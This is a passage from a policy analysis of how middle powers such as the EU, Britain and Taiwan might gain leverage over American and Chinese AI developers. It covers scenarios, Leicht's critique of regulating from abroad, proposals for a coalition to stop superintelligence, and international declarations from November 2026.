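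A supplier country might have more success if it demanded only a small amount of information. The American rule of January 2026 already requires companies that want to sell chips to China to list certain remote users and describe how the buyer will check its customers. Taiwan could put a similar condition on AI chip exports, requiring large buyers to say which developers will train models on the chips. Taiwan would probably need a new legal basis and at least quiet American consent to do this.

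## What scenarios and strategy proposals say about the future leverage of middle powers

As AI improves, the limited leverage that middle powers have over developers could grow or disappear. Analysts have written scenarios for both outcomes and proposed strategies that range from buying American models on better terms to forcing the United States and China to stop developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field).

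### Carnegie's four scenarios

In the Carnegie Endowment's October 2026 study, Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast the best models improve and by the "frontier premium", the gap between those models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. They call the scenario with fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World. Judging by their names, the other scenarios are a large gap with slow progress (Tiered Access), a small gap with fast progress (Transform or Die), and a small gap with slow progress (Adopt for Advantage).

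In Chokepoint World, a few developers build systems that competitors can't copy. More compute brings dramatic gains, developers learn to stop others from training on their models' answers, and export controls hold China back. The US government then has the means and the motive to keep the best models from foreigners, as it briefly did in June 2026. The study suggests that some middle powers should seek a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

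For a government that wants to regulate developers, and not just keep access to their models, a large gap has advantages and disadvantages. There are fewer developers to deal with, and restricting a dangerous model does more good because nobody else offers the same abilities. But a threat to close the market is weaker, because the country has no good substitute. Applied to regulation, the four combinations look roughly like this:

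| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Customers can switch, so the threat to close the market is strong, but other developers offer the same dangerous abilities | Regulators have time to write rules for a few developers, but losing their models is costly |
| Fast progress | Customers can switch, but rules go out of date and abilities spread within months | The threat to close the market is weak, and supply-chain positions matter most |

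Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that heavy use of compute could both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The same delay also matters more when progress is fast. Open-weight models are roughly six months behind the leader in cyber abilities. If an ability doubled every year, a model six months behind would have about 71% of the leader's ability. If it doubled every three months, that model would have only 25%.

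Even a large gap may have little effect on some industries. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht gave the example of a factory that takes 24 months to start making a product, so learning about a better material a few months late hardly matters. The delay would matter much more if automated factories could test each improvement quickly and use the results to make the next one.

Scenarios help identify the assumptions that a strategy depends on. A European threat to close the market, for example, depends on good substitutes, so it belongs on the left of the table. But the table's four equal boxes don't show how likely each scenario is. Winter-Levy and colleagues look for strategies that would work in several scenarios, and Chatham House, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), declines to say which future is most likely. For *How Experts Think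 AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy experts to make predictions for 2035, but the experts may all be wrong for the same reason. Governments can at least keep measuring how fast models improve and how far cheap models lag behind the best ones.

### Leicht's case against regulating development from abroad

Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht addresses people who campaign for AI safety, but most of the argument applies to governments too:

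1. Rules from abroad work best when few people are watching. Mid-level officials agree on technical provisions, companies get used to complying, and the rules are hard to remove by the time politicians notice. Leicht thinks this may explain the success of the EU's privacy law.
2. Politicians now pay close attention to AI, and the US government watches which foreign authorities give orders to American companies. European governments have to fear retaliation.
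3. A developer that finds a rule too burdensome can therefore ask Washington for help, and serious enforcement becomes unrealistic.
4. Campaigning for such rules also does harm. Americans come to see AI safety as a European import, and middle powers spend scarce leverage on benefits that go to the whole world.
5. Middle powers should instead prepare for the effects of AI at home, including attacks by people who misuse it and the loss of income to American AI companies.

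According to Leicht, developers can't build a separate model for Europe, so EU rules affect them the same way in practice even if those rules legally only set conditions for selling there.

The claim about attention doesn't hold for rules on services. Brazil's suspension of X and Australia's minimum age for social media were both front-page news, and the companies complied. The claim may hold for rules on development, but few foreign governments have tried to enforce any. Public attention can also help a regulator. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Many Americans might agree with a European rule requiring this even if they resented Europe imposing it.

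There is much better evidence of American retaliation, such as the US response to Canada's digital tax. However, the US government doesn't defend every developer equally, and it spent much of 2026 in disputes with Anthropic. It might still object to a European order against Anthropic because the order came from Europe. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage Europe to keep regulating American AI companies.

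The EU could threaten to retaliate in turn. Institut Delors' *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) counts 67 "critical chokepoints", goods for which the United States gets more than 80% of its imports from the EU, and describes them as hard to replace quickly. Its examples for the United States and China together include insulin, medical technology and specialised machinery. This dependence may discourage tariffs, but a high import share gives the EU less leverage if American factories make the same product. European leaders would also find it very hard to withhold insulin in a dispute about AI.

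Leicht's prediction about enforcement is the most important and least tested part of the argument. So far the AI Office has only asked questions, which fits the prediction but is also what one would expect of a small office in its first four months. A better test would be an order that costs OpenAI or Anthropic a lot of money. If the Commission issued one and kept it in place after the US government objected, Leicht's prediction would be wrong.

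Leicht concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is a very effective way to apply the AI Act, but doubts that the resulting transparency adds much to what California's SB 53 requires. This comparison leaves out that the EU, unlike California, can test a model and restrict its sale, although these powers add little if the EU is never willing to use them.

Much of what Leicht recommends is already under way. Most of the twenty jurisdictions studied by Schwab and colleagues already regulate the banks, platforms or public agencies that use AI, and they don't need Washington's consent to do so. This partly counters the view that middle powers are helpless, but rules for banks fall far short of a defence against pandemics or attacks on the power grid. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) also recommends that middle powers adapt AI to their own governments and economies,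 where they could compete and even lead.

A government can pursue both resilience and regulation more easily than a campaign group can. Leicht's advice to choose between them makes sense for a small group with few staff and one reputation. A government can pay for cyber defences while its regulator questions developers, and the answers may help the defenders. If a developer has to report what its new model can do, for example, hospitals and power companies can fix weaknesses sooner. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger acting together than separately.

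Another reply to Leicht is that a large market can still set conditions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) observes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". Leicht grants in *The Awareness Gap* that regulation could give middle powers some leverage if large parts of the world adopted rules that slowed the spread of AI. So the disagreement is partly about whether enough countries would act together.

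### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to use all their leverage at once. Their reasoning starts from *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that access to AI capabilities will matter far more than anything else in international politics. In its model, once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest. Their advantage can then only grow, until no other country can resist the leader.

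Middle powers can't win the AI race and, in Conjecture and ControlAI's model, lose diplomatic influence as companies in the superpowers automate more of the economy. The two organizations call the usual response the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower keeps its AI under control and respects its ally's independence after winning.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. It would take effect once the members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. They would ban dangerous AI research among themselves and put growing pressure on everyone else:

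1. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. If a country outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

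All members would impose each penalty together, so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group. A country could avoid the penalties by joining and accepting inspections. The plan points to inspection rules like those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that relies on American and Chinese leadership. Conjecture and ControlAI hope that as the coalition grows, one superpower will join and leave the other isolated.

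The GDP threshold is achievable. In *After the Rupture*, the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen proposes an alliance of democracies with about 30% of the world's GDP, though for other purposes. The population threshold is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population, so they would need India, or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia, to join them.

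Neither threshold measures control over AI. The EU, Britain and India would together pass both, but without Taiwan, South Korea and Japan they could withhold little from chipmakers except ASML's machines.

Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take to stop development from outside, but thinks it is politically impossible. Members cannot back out gradually, and each has a large incentive to defect. Suppose membership costs a country $20 billion a year in lost trade, and the United States offers it trade and access to models worth another $30 billion a year if it leaves. Staying would then cost it $50 billion a year in total. If its departure would lower the coalition's chance of success by one percentage point, staying for the year makes sense only if the country values success at more than $5 trillion. A government would stay if it expected superintelligence to kill its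 citizens, but leave if it thought of AI mainly as an industry.

The coalition could punish members that leave, but this would make hesitant countries less willing to join. Most governments don't seem to have the conviction the plan requires. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a widely shared wish to control how AI is built and used within a country's own borders, which is much less ambitious than stopping AI development elsewhere. According to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. The US government benefits if middle powers believe this, but the coalition would still have trouble attracting and keeping members.

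The United States may also be trying to keep its partners out of rival groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The initiative's 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. The draft says members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters, which reported the letter in August, couldn't establish whether officials would send it.

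Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that the plan depends on timing, because even complete economic isolation might not stop the United States or China if either believed that superintelligence was close. That point may be near. In late November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). By the plan's own reasoning, a coalition that took several years to form would probably have to rely on military threats.

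### Buying together, bargaining and helping the United States

Brookings suggests a more modest coalition in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would sign binding agreements to buy AI systems together, especially for hospitals, power grids, railways and other regulated sectors. Suppliers would get reliable customers and data from real operations. The countries would share the most expensive work, such as large training runs, and keep national control over how they use the results.

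Joint purchases could give the group some direct leverage over American developers, because a company that refused a safety test would lose hospital contracts in several countries at once. The group would give up this leverage if it insisted on European or Japanese operators for security reasons, because OpenAI would then have no contract to lose. Brookings would still have the group use American models where it could adapt them cheaply and securely, but mainly wants to give countries a choice of supplier. It also advises against using supplies such as lithography machines to apply pressure.

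The plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings acknowledges that existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions. It would also leave American control of chips largely intact. For example, Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings praises, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips to build AI for robots and factories. Brookings thinks Washington might respond to a coalition by putting conditions on chip licences, or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining.

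Chatham House proposes that countries bargain for guaranteed access to AI models. A country could offer a developer a scarce component in return for long-term use of its models, or offer the US government energy and land for data centres. It recommends written agreements that state each side's obligations and the conditions for suspending access, and advises countries to bargain before they commit themselves.

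A developer can't give such a guarantee alone, because its host government can overrule it, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: higher prices, reduced supply when computing power is scarce, and a complete cutoff. Competing suppliers help with prices, and data centres in several countries help with reduced supply. For a cutoff, Leicht suggests secure domestic systems for the most sensitive work and a somewhat weaker model from an ally as a backup, but sees no complete protection. These measures wouldn't change how developers build models, but they might help a regulator indirectly, because a country with a backup has less to fear if a developer leaves.

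*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the view that the United States needs allies to beat China to superintelligence. It proposes that middle powers help in return for continued access to the best AI and military technology. It also proposes that they build their own factories, robots and chips so that the United States still needs them later.

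The post goes further than Brookings or Chatham House by proposing that middle powers press the United States to change the models themselves, so that any superintelligence it builds refuses to help crush other countries. As first steps, middle powers would ask to see the rules of behaviour for powerful models used in the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. If the United States did build superintelligence this way, it would protect middle powers however far behind they fell.

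The weakness of this proposal is that the United States could accept its allies' help now and break its promise once it no longer needed them. The proposal acknowledges that securing the reward is hard. One of its suggestions is to place American data centres where others could easily attack them, which the Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept. Allies would also need a way to check that the model running in an American military data centre was the one they had inspected.

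| Plan | What middle powers offer or threaten | What they ask for | Change in how developers build models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Sanctions, up to complete isolation | An end to work on superintelligence | Very large, if it works |
| Brookings | Joint purchases | A choice of suppliers | Possible, through purchasing conditions |
| Chatham House | Components, energy, land and money | Guaranteed access | None |
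| Effective Altruism Forum post | Help against China | Access, then safeguards in American models | Significant, if the United States keeps its word |

A middle power could also try to become a host government. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain, and wants governments to be able to block such sales. If DeepMind had stayed independent, British officials would have had much more authority over it, though it might not have remained a leading developer without Google's money and computing power.

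Leicht told Reed that a group of allied democracies could build a competitive frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. By that estimate, it would now cost about $600 billion. The group would need roughly 3 million advanced chips, which the US government could stop Nvidia from selling. It would also need American coding agents, at least at first. Leicht doesn't expect any government to pay for this. Even if the group succeeded, its members would have a host government's powers only over their own developer.

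### The declarations of November 2026

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Ten companies also signed, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers among them. The others are Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

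The United States, China, Britain, Google and Meta didn't sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which describes protecting the public as a "collective responsibility". The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a company could decide that outside testing was not appropriate and still claim to have kept its promise.

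The signatures could have some indirect legal effect. A consumer protection agency might treat a broken promise as deceptive, and the EU's AI Office could ask a company what it had done to meet its commitments. Both would be using powers they had before the declaration.

On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). No country has to respond to this appeal. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States and China can each veto binding measures in the Security Council. Leicht similarly argues, in response to earlier UN proposals, that the organisation has no real power over an issue if a major power objects.

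On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both host governments, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

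The compact is still an unsigned proposal. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but they are free to decline. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the text or weaken it until it required nothing new. Even if both agreed, the declaration would not be legally binding, so each government would still have to impose the rules on its own developers.

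The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that governments can't wait that long to act. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, they will be almost five times as large by then. Britain could act sooner by passing its own law to bind developers that sell there. But Burnham wants to agree on international principles first, and the government has no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
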